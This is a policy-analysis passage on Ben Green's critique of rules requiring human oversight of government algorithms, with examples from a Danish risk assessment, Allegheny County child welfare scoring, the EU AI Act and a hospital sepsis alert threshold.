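In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. He argues that agencies can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person is supposed to correct it, and that when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person instead of taking responsibility.

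*The Hidden Governance in AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) warns that automation bias and the design of software and procedures can turn "decision support into decision displacement". An agency may then be letting the software decide without ever having openly chosen to.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that using it is appropriate and provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives could then review this justification and reject it. The Danish risk assessment resembles the first half of his proposal, since a system cannot launch until every question has a satisfactory answer. But the people who answer work for the agency that wants to use the system, so the assessment lacks the outside approval that Green considers necessary.

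Supporters of oversight rules can accept much of Green's evidence and still want to keep the rules. The poor results come mostly from asking people to spot mistakes without much time or extra information. Allegheny County's child welfare workers, who could read a family's full history, often caught faulty scores and had the power to disregard them. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone.

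This reply justifies keeping the right to override, but not treating that right as proof that a tool is safe. Green has a stronger argument about who should have to provide the evidence. An agency that relies on its staff to catch errors can test, before the tool affects anyone, whether they do so. If they catch too few, the agency should improve the tool or decide not to use it.

His argument may apply even more strongly to adjustable thresholds. When a vendor recommends a range and the customer picks a number within it, either can blame the choice of number for bad results. The University of Michigan chose its original sepsis threshold from the vendor's recommended range, but the scores were no better than guessing before clinicians suspected sepsis, so no threshold could have made the alerts useful at that stage. An organisation therefore needs to check that at least one setting in a range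 works well enough before offering the range to staff.
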